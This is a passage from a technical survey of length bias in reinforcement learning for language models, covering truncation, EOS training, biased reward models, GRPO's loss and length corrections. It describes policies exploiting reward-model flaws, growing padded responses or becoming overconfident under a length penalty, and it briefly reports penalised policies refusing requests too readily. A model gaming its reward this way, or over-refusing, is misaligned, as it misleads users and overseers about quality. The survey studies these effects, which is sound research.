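A pipeline can also limit reasoning without cutting off the answer. At a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, the software in Khatri and colleagues' recipe inserts a sentence saying that time is up and the policy should give its final answer. The policy then has about 2,000 tokens to answer. The checker therefore has an answer to score, so sound reasoning that was nearly complete can still earn a reward.

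Khatri and colleagues compared interruptions with *DAPO*'s deduction, using a cap of 14,000 tokens and a zone of 2,000. They applied the deduction only to correct responses, so a long wrong answer scored no worse than a short one. Each run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours. Switching from interruptions to the deduction did not improve performance, and the projected final pass rates differed by less than the margin of error. No run used truncation alone, so the comparison doesn't test *DLER*'s central claim.

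With interruptions, the policy loses little by reasoning until the software stops it, so it may not learn to stop by itself, and users may then need the same mechanism. The policy also has to follow the inserted sentence for the interruption to work. Truncation stayed below 2% in the largest model, which Khatri and colleagues attribute partly to that model's better instruction-following.

Khatri and colleagues recommend watching the truncation rate closely. With batches of 768 responses, rates of 10% to 15% typically destabilised training, and performance did not recover without intervention. *DLER*'s runs began with far more truncation and remained stable, so a high rate alone does not reliably predict instability. Whether the rate is rising or falling may matter more. *DLER* gives truncated responses a reward of zero, and the policy quickly learns to finish, whereas truncation often increased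 over time in Khatri and colleagues' unstable runs. They also say that truncated responses reduced the effective batch size, which suggests that their update excluded them. That would have weakened the policy's incentive to finish.

### Training the EOS probability directly

These methods change the reward or the generation process, and the policy learns where to save tokens. A pipeline can instead train the policy to produce an EOS token at a chosen point. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* as an alternative to one part of their method.

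Their main method, Dynamic Co-Evolution (DCE), uses the same model in two roles. As the student, it receives a problem and writes a response. As the teacher, it also receives a verified solution, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. After every step, both roles use the updated weights. DCE raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on four math competitions from 19.5% to 65.8%, but the average response grew from 3,922 tokens to 19,046.

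To shorten the responses, Yin and colleagues took those with correct answers and cut each one just after its last boxed answer. If the checker still accepted the shortened response, they added this loss at the cut:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EOS}} = 1 - p_\theta(\text{EOS} \mid x, y^{\text{cut}})$$

They compared it with training on concise rewrites. The model rewrote its own responses without seeing the verified solutions, and they trained on a rewrite only if it was shorter, ended naturally and had the correct answer.

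| Method | Qwen3-8B, accuracy / tokens | Qwen3-4B, accuracy / tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DCE | 65.76% / 19,046 | 60.00% / 19,360 |
| DCE with the EOS loss | 61.11% / 16,067 | 32.71% / 7,169 |
| DCE with concise rewrites | 65.97% / 17,561 | 61.88% / 17,265 |

The EOS loss shortened the larger model's responses by 2,979 tokens and lowered its accuracy by 4.65 points. The effect varied by benchmark. Accuracy rose by almost 3 points on AIME 2024 but fell by more than 9 on both AIME 2026 and the Harvard-MIT tournament. In the smaller model, DCE's accuracy fell by nearly half.

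A separate measurement by Yin and colleagues suggests a reason. They took a fixed set of wrong responses and measured how likely the model was to stop at the end of each one. During training with DCE and concise rewrites, that probability fell from 92.6% to 26.3%, while the model became more likely to produce words such as "Wait" where a response had begun to correct itself. Accuracy therefore rose as the model became more likely to continue after a mistake. The EOS loss uses only correct responses, but on a new problem the model's boxed answer may be wrong, and a model that had learned to stop after any boxed answer would not correct it. Yin and colleagues did not measure how often the model trained with the EOS loss stops after wrong answers.

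The form of the loss may also matter. The size of its gradient with respect to the EOS token's raw score, before the model converts scores to probabilities, is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current EOS probability. At $p = 0.01$ this is about 0.01, whereas the usual loss, $-\log p$, would give 0.99. The penalty therefore has little effect where EOS is very unlikely and is strongest where its probability is near 0.5. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy was also still rising at the last checkpoint, from 60.1% at step 150 to 61.1% at step 200, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

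## How reward models and training losses come to favour long responses

Most of the penalties described so far shorten responses, counteracting a policy's tendency to lengthen them. This tendency can come from a reward model that has learned to give longer responses higher scores. The training loss can also favour length, even when the reward does not depend on it.

### From preference pairs to longer responses

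In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced length bias from the preference data to the trained policy, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three datasets. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to general questions. In Stack, answers to technical questions were ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, one of them after being told, for example, to be unhelpful.

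| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens, before / after PPO | 100 / 230 | 203 / 257 | 59 / 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at similar length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The preference for length in the data is moderate, but the Bradley-Terry loss turns it into a difference in scores. Suppose a reward model could detect nothing except which response was longer, and the longer one won with probability $p$. The loss would then be lowest with a score gap of

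$$r(\text{longer}) - r(\text{shorter}) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is 0.23 for WebGPT and 0.54 for RLCD.

A real reward model detects more than length, but length is easier to detect than quality. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer response is right 5.7 percentage points more often than guessing, and the trained reward model is right only 11.5 points more often. On the other two datasets, choosing the longer response also achieves a little under half of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

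Singhal and colleagues tracked the score gap of every training pair over several passes through the data. Most gaps stayed near zero, so the model learned little from most pairs. When the model was confident, it usually favoured the longer response, whether it was right or wrong. A small set of easy pairs may therefore teach a reward model to rely on length. Length imbalance in the data explains only part of this reliance. When they balanced the RLCD pairs by length, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

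These correlations are measured across eight responses to the same prompt, and GRPO also computes advantages by comparing responses to the same prompt. A correlation of 0.72 means that differences in length account for about half of the variance in the scores ($0.72^2 \approx 0.52$). An optimiser that makes high-scoring responses more probable will mostly make longer ones more probable. On WebGPT, the average response more than doubled in length.

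### What remains of the gain at equal length

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of PPO's reward gain came from length by grouping responses into 20-token length bands and comparing the average scores before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands.

The 2% estimate is uncertain because the policy's responses grew so much longer during training that few length bands contained many responses from both before and after. A second run with a KL penalty three times as strong kept the average response at 120 tokens, which allowed a fairer comparison. In that run, the share of the reward gain that remained when comparing responses of similar length was 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack. Length therefore still explains more than 80% of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

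They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

The length formula gives the highest reward to responses of a target length $L$. On WebGPT, where $L$ was 156 tokens, a panel of AI judges preferred the policy trained with the formula to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the learned reward model. The formula did slightly better than the learned reward model on Stack (59% against 58%) and RLCD (64% against 63%).

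A preference for long responses among the judges would not fully explain the results of the policy trained on the length formula. That policy's responses averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. When Singhal and colleagues instead sampled eight responses to each WebGPT question from the starting model and kept the longest, these averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Training must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to lengthen its responses in more natural ways, such as by adding description. Without the KL penalty, responses grew to 167 tokens and won 53%. The experiment shows that the learned reward models contributed little beyond what a length target and a KL penalty could achieve, though the judges may have cared about more than length.

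### Length in the reward models of 2025 and 2026

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured length bias in an older reward model built on the language model DeBERTa and in four recent ones at or near the top of the RewardBench2 leaderboard. The first column of figures gives the correlation between score and length over a whole benchmark, and the second gives it among 64 responses to the same prompt.

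| Reward model | Whole benchmark | Same prompt | Accuracy, concise / verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.61 | 0.17 | 49.5% / 83.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | 81.2% / 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 75.2% / 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 84.9% / 71.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | 79.3% / 67.5% |

The whole-benchmark figures look worrying but are hard to interpret. Some prompts call for long answers, and if a reward model also happens to score answers to those prompts highly, the correlation rises even if the model never prefers the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning compares responses to the same prompt, so the second column matters more. Even the DeBERTa model reaches only 0.17 there, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023. The prompts and policies differ between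 the two sets of results, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

*PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training dataset, reports a similar mild preference for longer responses. For each of 5,000 prompts, a reward model chose among five responses. The chosen responses were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the longest response was chosen 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

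Even a weak preference for long responses can affect a policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO for 600 steps, using the Skywork-Llama reward model from the table. The average response grew from 192 to 204 tokens, a small change compared with the doubling on WebGPT, but training capped responses at 256 tokens, so they had little room to grow.

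### Length that earns its reward and length that does not

Longer responses often contain more content, so a correlation between length and score cannot show whether they deserve their higher scores. A better test is to change the length while keeping the content the same.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, tested process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. They lengthened steps without changing the meaning, either by duplicating them or by having a language model reword them. The longer versions consistently received higher scores. Duplicating a step adds no information, so the higher scores for duplicated steps were clearly unwarranted.

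Zheng and colleagues score a whole solution by its lowest-scoring step. An additional step can therefore never raise the score, so the length bias should favour longer steps rather than more of them. When the ordinary process reward model chose among 16 solutions by Llama-3-70B on the MATH500 benchmark, its choices averaged 556 tokens and 44.8% were correct. A version corrected for length chose solutions that averaged 313 tokens, and 49.2% were correct. This suggests that some of the length the ordinary model rewarded did not help it find correct answers.

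The last column of the earlier table comes from a similar test by Fein and colleagues. For each grade-school mathematics problem, a language model wrote a wrong answer and a correct one of roughly equal length, then rewrote the correct one at more than twice the length. The DeBERTa model could not distinguish the correct answer from the wrong one when their lengths were similar, but it scored the longer version of the correct answer above the wrong one 83.7% of the time.

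The four recent reward models erred in the opposite direction, more often ranking a correct answer below a wrong one when the correct answer was verbose. The rewriting may have introduced mistakes, which would justify part of the drop. Still, Fein and colleagues blame the training data, which developers had selected to remove the preference for length, apparently overcorrecting. A whole-benchmark correlation can also be misleading. AllenAI-Llama-8B's was 0.37, but the model lost 25 points of accuracy on verbose answers.

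The best example of length deserving a higher reward comes from a test in which Singhal and colleagues kept the longest of eight responses. On Stack, the longest responses won 57% of the time against ordinary samples from the same model. A general preference for length is unlikely to explain this result, because the same panel of judges gave the longest responses no clear advantage on WebGPT (48%) or RLCD (52%). An answer to a technical question may be more useful when it includes an extra command or an explanation that shorter answers omit. A reward model that ignored length would still score such an answer higher for its content.

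### A length bias in the loss

Policies trained on checkable rewards, which ignore length, also often write longer and longer responses. Many researchers have taken this growth as a sign of more advanced reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that GRPO's loss causes part of it. The loss averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over the responses. Leaving aside the limit on probability changes, the update is

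$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of response $i$. Suppose two wrong responses both have an advantage of −1. The table shows the weight on each of their tokens.

| Wrong response | Divided by its own length | Divided by a constant 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | −0.002 | −0.0005 |
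| 2,000 tokens | −0.0005 | −0.0005 |

Dividing by the response's own length makes the penalty on each token of the longer response a quarter of that on each token of the shorter one. The inner sum in the formula is the gradient of the whole response's log-probability, so the update is the same as if each response had a reward of $A_i/|y_i|$. The two wrong responses then have rewards of −0.002 and −0.0005, so the longer one is penalised less. If both responses were correct and had an advantage of +1, the shorter one would be reinforced more.

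*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and adds an experiment in which a policy trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained on correct responses alone. This fits the formula, although adding incorrect responses may change more than length.

It is less clear how much this lengthens responses overall. The advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so if correct and wrong responses are equally long, the pressure to shorten correct ones cancels the pressure to lengthen wrong ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) makes a similar argument and calls the effect in GRPO not very significant. It describes a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that limits probability changes for whole responses at once and so leaves far more tokens out of the update.

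The cancellation assumes that the policy changes the length of all its responses together. A policy that writes differently when it is stuck can lengthen its wrong responses while shortening its correct ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues' results give some evidence of this. Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the length cap, and also drops GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with each method. Responses kept growing under GRPO after the reward had begun to level off, but this growth largely stopped under Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers on five benchmarks were also substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, without a loss of accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with additional mathematics training showed the same difference in length between the two methods.

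Because Dr. GRPO removes two divisions, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of dividing by length. Responses still grew with Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising, so the loss does not explain all the growth. Liu, Chen and colleagues used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, but that score reflects the whole training setup, including the base model and the choice of problems. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct responses with training on wrong ones and found the same performance trends after switching to the corrected loss. The bias can therefore affect length without changing conclusions about accuracy.

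PPO's formula does not divide the loss by response length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that all five public implementations they list do, including TRL. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every row has the same length. Singhal and colleagues also trained with TRL, so the division may have contributed to the growth in response length they observed, but it cannot explain the correlations between length and reward in their reward models, because reward model training comes before PPO.

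*What Broke & Why* recommends Dr. GRPO, which changes the divisor in the loss, when responses get longer but accuracy does not improve. A reward model that favours length can produce the same symptom, and changing the divisor would not fix a biased reward. Logging the lengths of good and bad responses separately may help to identify the cause, since a bias in the loss should mainly lengthen the bad ones, while a bias in the reward should lengthen both.

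### Where the length cap stops growth

If longer responses keep scoring higher, the policy moves towards the length at which responses no longer end before the cap. Where it stops then depends on the reward for a truncated response. A simple model shows how. Suppose the score of a finished response rises by $b$ per token, up to $bC$ at a cap of $C$ tokens, and a truncated response gets a constant $c$. Training can shift the average length $\mu$ that responses would have without a cap, but individual lengths vary around it in a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The average reward is highest where

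$$b\,\Phi(z) = \frac{bC - c}{s}\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{C-\mu}{s}$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of responses that finish and $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The left side is the gain from one more token on responses that finish, and the right side is the loss on responses that the extra token pushes past the cap. The table uses a cap of 1,000 tokens, a standard deviation of 100 and a score that rises to 2 at the cap.

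| Reward for a truncated response | Average length where growth stops | Truncation rate |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | about 750 tokens | 0.6% |
| −1 | about 810 tokens | 3% |
| 1 | about 870 tokens | 10% |
| 1.5 | about 930 tokens | 23% |
| 2 | no stopping point | approaches 100% |

In the last row, a truncated response scores as well as a finished one of maximum length, so nothing discourages the policy from reaching the length cap. Removing truncated responses before computing the advantages has a similar effect in this model, because only finished responses count and their average score keeps rising with length. The upper rows correspond to fixed penalties for a missing EOS token.

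The table is inferred from invented numbers and ignores the KL penalty, and a real reward model's preference for length may level off well before the cap. But several experiments support parts of the argument, including the claim that a policy's response length follows the reward's dependence on length. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trains policies on the scores of a learned critic that favours short responses. The critic's average score falls from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of responses to 0.13 for those at the cap. Much of that drop reflects correctness, since accuracy falls from 92% to 14%, but even among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, score and length have a correlation of −0.43. A policy trained on these scores shortened its responses by 35%. In three further runs that removed progressively more of the length dependence, response length changed by −4%, +13% and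 +34%.

Rewarding length can also make a policy write responses that reach the length cap, as happened in experiments with Xin and colleagues' linear length bonus and with the query rewriter for short videos.

Evidence is weaker on what happens when the policy cannot make its responses longer. On Stack, the starting model's responses were already close to the length limit, and Singhal and colleagues suggest this is probably why more than half of the reward gain there did not come from length. A length limit may therefore push training towards other features. But Stack also differs in subject, and technical answers may offer more features for a reward model to learn.

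None of these experiments kept a length-biased reward model fixed and changed only how truncated responses were treated, so they provide no measurements to compare with the stopping points in the table.

GRPO's loss may further weaken the deterrent against reaching the cap. If a truncated response counts as wrong, the loss spreads its negative advantage over as many tokens as the cap allows. With a cap of 32,000 tokens, the penalty on each token is one-sixteenth of that for a 2,000-token wrong answer with the same advantage. On problems that the policy rarely solves, it could then be penalised less for running to the cap than for giving a shorter wrong answer. This follows from the formula, but Liu, Chen and colleagues report the length of wrong answers, not how often responses reached the cap.

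## Corrections for length bias and their side effects

Developers can also correct a length-biased score directly, however the pipeline handles truncated responses. They have subtracted a multiple of the response's length from the score, trained reward models to separate length from quality, removed the length trend from finished scores, and rescaled rewards within a GRPO group. These corrections usually shorten responses, but a policy that no longer gains from length may exploit another flaw in the reward model.

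### Subtracting a multiple of length

The simplest correction charges a fixed price per token:

$$r'(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

This deduction applies from the first token, whereas *DAPO*'s soft overlong punishment starts shortly before the cap. The deduction does not depend on whether the response is finished, but responses that reach the cap lose the most.

The penalty $\alpha$ is hard to choose because developers can't observe how much of the rise in score with length is justified by better content. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for every 100 extra tokens, of which better content justifies 0.3. An $\alpha$ of 0.002 per token removes the unjustified part. An $\alpha$ of 0.005 removes the whole trend, so the policy no longer gains from adding useful content. The trend may also not be linear. Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that scores stop rising with length beyond roughly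 100 tokens, in which case a constant penalty would be too low for short responses or too high for long ones.

Zheng and colleagues tested this deduction on process reward models for mathematics. The reward model chose among 16 solutions from each of three policies. The deduction made the chosen solutions 6% to 14% shorter on average and changed average accuracy over two benchmarks by at most 0.3 points.

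The full method also trains a second network, the bias estimator, to recognise verbose style. It receives each step with random noise added, which is meant to hide the meaning but leave signs of verbosity. Training encourages the estimator's output to correlate with length and discourages the reward model's output from doing so. With Llama-3-70B as the policy, average accuracy rose from 57.9% to 61.5% and average length fell from 440 to 258 tokens. So most of the improvement came from the estimator and its training, not from the fixed penalty for length.

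### A separate output for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, had already divided the work in a similar way. They gave one reward model two outputs, $r^Q$ for quality and $r^L$ for length. The usual Bradley-Terry loss applies to their sum, so together they have to predict which response people prefer. For each response, a further term pushes the outputs apart:

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, |y|)\big| - \rho(r^L, |y|)$$

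Here $\rho$ is the correlation within a training batch. The loss is lowest when the quality output $r^Q$ is uncorrelated with length and the length output $r^L$ is perfectly correlated with it. Another term keeps the weights of the two outputs orthogonal. Reinforcement learning then uses only $r^Q$.

On test pairs from OpenAssistant, a set of human-ranked conversations, the rank correlation between score and length (Kendall's $\tau$) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the results are less reassuring when the pairs are split by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter response.

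| Reward model | Accuracy, longer response preferred | Accuracy, shorter response preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

People preferred the longer response in 66% of pairs. Assuming few pairs were equal in length, the ordinary model chose the longer response in about 78% of pairs and ODIN in about 73%. ODIN's scores had almost no correlation with length across the whole test set, but it still favoured the longer of two responses to the same prompt more often than people did.

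Policies trained with ODIN nevertheless did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared policies at similar average lengths, so a verbose policy could not win through the judge's length bias. At 210 tokens and above, GPT-4 rated the best ODIN policies higher, even though the baselines could also use a length penalty and a limit on extreme rewards. Eight college students also preferred the ODIN policies.

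According to Lamparth and colleagues, two later groups had less success when they re-implemented ODIN. In one case, the ODIN policy won 28% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 31%, but it also wrote shorter responses (206 tokens against 261). In the other, the ODIN policy did worse than the model it started from, so that training run may have failed.

### Removing the length trend after training

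*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) corrects a reward model's scores without changing the model. The method collects scores for many responses, fits a smooth curve of score against length, and subtracts from each response's score the curve's value at that response's length. This assumes that true quality does not, on average, depend on length. The paper reports that RewardBench accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points across 33 reward models. DPO policies trained on the corrected scores also gained about 7 to 9.5 points in length-controlled win rate, a measure that adjusts for the judge's preference for length.

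Such a curve can confuse differences between prompts with differences between responses. The invented example below fits a straight line to data from two prompts, one that calls for short answers and one that calls for long ones.

| Prompt | Length | Score | Fitted trend | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Simple question | 200 | 1 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Complex question | 300 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
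| Complex question | 400 | 3 | 3.2 | −0.2 |

The original scores are the same for short and long answers to the same question. After the correction, the shorter answer scores 0.8 higher for both questions, although the correlation between length and score over all four answers is now exactly zero. GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so this correction would create a bias against longer responses.

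Lamparth and colleagues found a similar pattern in five real reward models. They generated 64 responses per prompt with a small Llama model and had each reward model choose the best one, with and without calibration. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, calibration reduced the average size of the overall correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. The table shows the correlation among responses to the same prompt, how often a judge preferred the calibrated choice to the original one, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

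| Reward model | Same-prompt correlation, before / after | Win rate | GSM8K accuracy, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.17 / 0.05 | 50.4% | 32.8% / 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 / −0.10 | 48.7% | 71.5% / 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 / −0.07 | 50.1% | 68.3% / 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 / −0.14 | 48.2% | 71.9% / 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 / −0.23 | 51.2% | 65.8% / 66.2% |

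After calibration, all four recent models favoured shorter responses to the same prompt, and in three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. On GSM8K, however, the remaining correlations between length and score were positive. The effects on quality were small, except that AllenAI's model lost 3.6 points on GSM8K. The test used the calibration's default strength, which its developers say users can adjust.

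Zheng and colleagues' comparison supports the same conclusion, since accuracy fell with all three policies. With Llama-3-70B, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 44.8% to 39.0%, and the chosen solutions became slightly longer. However, their reward models give each step a score between 0 and 1, and the calibration was designed for a very different setting.

A correction by Fein and colleagues avoids the confusion between prompts by finding the direction in the reward model's hidden state that separates long from short responses to the same prompt, and removing it. In Lamparth and colleagues' test, this moved the same-prompt correlation towards zero for all five models. The win rate was between 51.5% and 54.4% for four of them but 46.2% for AllenAI's model, which had scored longer responses slightly lower even before the correction. Lamparth and Fein worked on both papers, so a test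 by another group would be useful.

### Rescaling rewards within a group

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the reward by a factor instead of subtracting from it. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), uses

$$\hat{R}_i = R_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,|y_i|/\bar{\ell}}$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length of the group's responses. With $\alpha = 0.33$, the setting for mathematics and code, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward, one of half that length 86%, and one of twice that length 60%. Because the factor depends on the group's average, a hard problem that needs long solutions does not incur a larger penalty overall.

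The argument against subtracting a length penalty is that the policy can always gain reward by shortening its response, however bad the response is. If the reward is instead multiplied by a length factor, a response with a reward of 0 stays at 0 at any length. In Li and colleagues' experiments, adding a separate length term to the reward shortened responses quickly and reduced the task reward at every strength they tried. However, Zheng and colleagues' length deduction preserved accuracy.

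GRPO's normalisation also weakens the argument that rescaling protects poor responses. If every response in a group has a reward of 0.1, the rescaled rewards differ only because of length, and normalisation magnifies these tiny differences exactly as it would if every reward were 0.9. The protection works only when the rewards within the group differ.

Multiplication also requires rewards that are never negative. If two responses both score −2 and keep 75% and 60% of their rewards, they end up with −1.5 and −1.2, so the longer one wins. Reward model scores are often negative, but for chat Li and colleagues use a converted score that always lies between 0 and 1. They adopted this conversion to make training more stable:

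$$R = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y) - r_\phi(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference response to the same prompt.

They choose $\alpha$ in a short trial at the start of training, taking the largest value that, in nearly every group, would not give a negative advantage to a response with the group's highest reward and average length. This can't protect every good response, because if 15 of 16 solutions are correct, the longer correct ones will usually fall below the group's average reward.

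For chat, they trained Qwen3 models for 400 steps with reasoning mode off and $\alpha$ set to 0.00133. The table gives scores and average response lengths in tokens on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto, two benchmarks in which a language model judges the responses. Only the AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled.

| Model | Arena-Hard-Auto, score / length | AlpacaEval, score / length |
|---|---|---|
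| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 / 1,171 | 50.2 / 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 / 2,343 | 53.5 / 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR3 | 92.8 / 1,178 | 55.8 / 765 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 / 1,139 | 40.1 / 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 / 2,374 | 33.9 / 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 85.9 / 1,377 | 44.1 / 859 |

GR3 raised the 8-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard-Auto score from 77.2 to 92.8 with almost no change in response length. Ordinary GRPO produced most of that gain but doubled the length. GR3's 2.2-point lead has no reported margin of error and could be chance, so its main benefit is shorter responses. Leaving the length bias uncorrected also hurt the smaller model, whose length-controlled score fell below its starting point under ordinary GRPO.

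Such a small $\alpha$ halves the length, which is surprising because doubling a response from the group's average length lowers its reward by only about 0.13%. The conversion of scores to values between 0 and 1 may explain this. When a response scores about as well as the reference, one more point from the reward model raises $R$ from 0.5 to 0.73, and the length factor hardly matters. When it scores 7 points above the reference, one more point raises $R$ by only 0.0006, less than the 0.0013 loss from doubling the length. The penalty would then outweigh the gain from a higher score only once the policy is far ahead of the reference. This fits the training curves, in which responses first grew and later became shorter.

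### Shorter responses, more confidence and fewer correct answers

Lamparth and colleagues asked what else changes when a correction succeeds in shortening responses. They subtracted a multiple of length from the score:

$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tok}}}{100}$$

where $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $n_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which Li and colleagues also used for chat. They trained with $\lambda$ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value and GRPO groups of four responses. At $\lambda = 8$, a response of 200 tokens loses 16 points.

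| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, while TriviaQA requires the policy to write its own answer to a factual question. For TriviaQA, the policy also had to state how likely its answer was to be correct. The calibration error measures how far these stated probabilities were from the actual accuracy. At $\lambda = 8$, the policy was wrong much more often but stated slightly higher confidence. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer came with a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

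Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed close to their starting values, so the penalty caused the damage rather than training in general. The damage did not show up in MMLU scores. Its size is less certain, because the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 29% to 52%. At $\lambda = 4$, the interval runs from 47% to 57%, which is compatible with no loss.

The researchers call this reward bias substitution. Removing one shortcut from the reward leads the policy to rely more on another, in this case sounding confident. Their explanation is that hedges such as "I'm not certain, but" take up tokens, so a length penalty adds to the incentive to drop them. Other studies have found that reward models already score hedges lower.

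This explains the rise in confidence better than it explains the wrong answers. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, 15 of them because accuracy fell. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model gave higher scores to confident responses in these runs, and they did not count refusals. The length penalty could also have lowered accuracy by removing useful content. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a length penalty can do hidden harm, but weaker evidence that the policy replaced length with confidence.

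The length cap may also have contributed. Responses averaged around 200 tokens and the cap was 256, so many probably reached it, but the published training curves do not include the truncation rate. A truncated response loses more than 20 points at $\lambda = 8$, so the penalty may have changed how often responses finished as well as how long they were.

Miao and colleagues (2025) found a different side effect when they applied the same kind of penalty with PPO to three models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4's preference for the trained policies still declined late in training, and the policies refused requests too readily. The paper gives examples of these refusals but does not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalised policy.

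### Why a fixed set of responses cannot reveal the exchange

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a benchmark of existing responses. They check whether its scores still correlate with length and whether it still prefers the better response. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably distinguish a removed bias from a relocated one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The argument runs as follows:

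1. The benchmark shows how the correction changes the scores of the responses in it.
2. Reinforcement learning applies the corrected scores to other responses, the ones the policy writes.
3. When length earns less, the policy moves towards its own shorter responses and adopts whatever else those have in common.
4. What they have in common depends on the policy. One model's short responses may be clear and correct, another's overconfident and wrong.
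5. The benchmark results are the same for both models, because neither model's responses are in the benchmark.

A simplified case makes this exact. Suppose responses vary in length, confidence and quality, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward adds the three together. The correction removes length. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the average confidence and quality of the trained policy's responses then change by

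$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}$$

compared with training on the uncorrected reward. Here $\rho_{LC}$ and $\rho_{LQ}$ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality in the starting policy's responses. The table takes $\beta = 1$ and four starting policies. It follows the construction in the proof, with signs chosen so that shorter responses are more confident, as in the experiment.

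| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better, but more confident |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias relocated |
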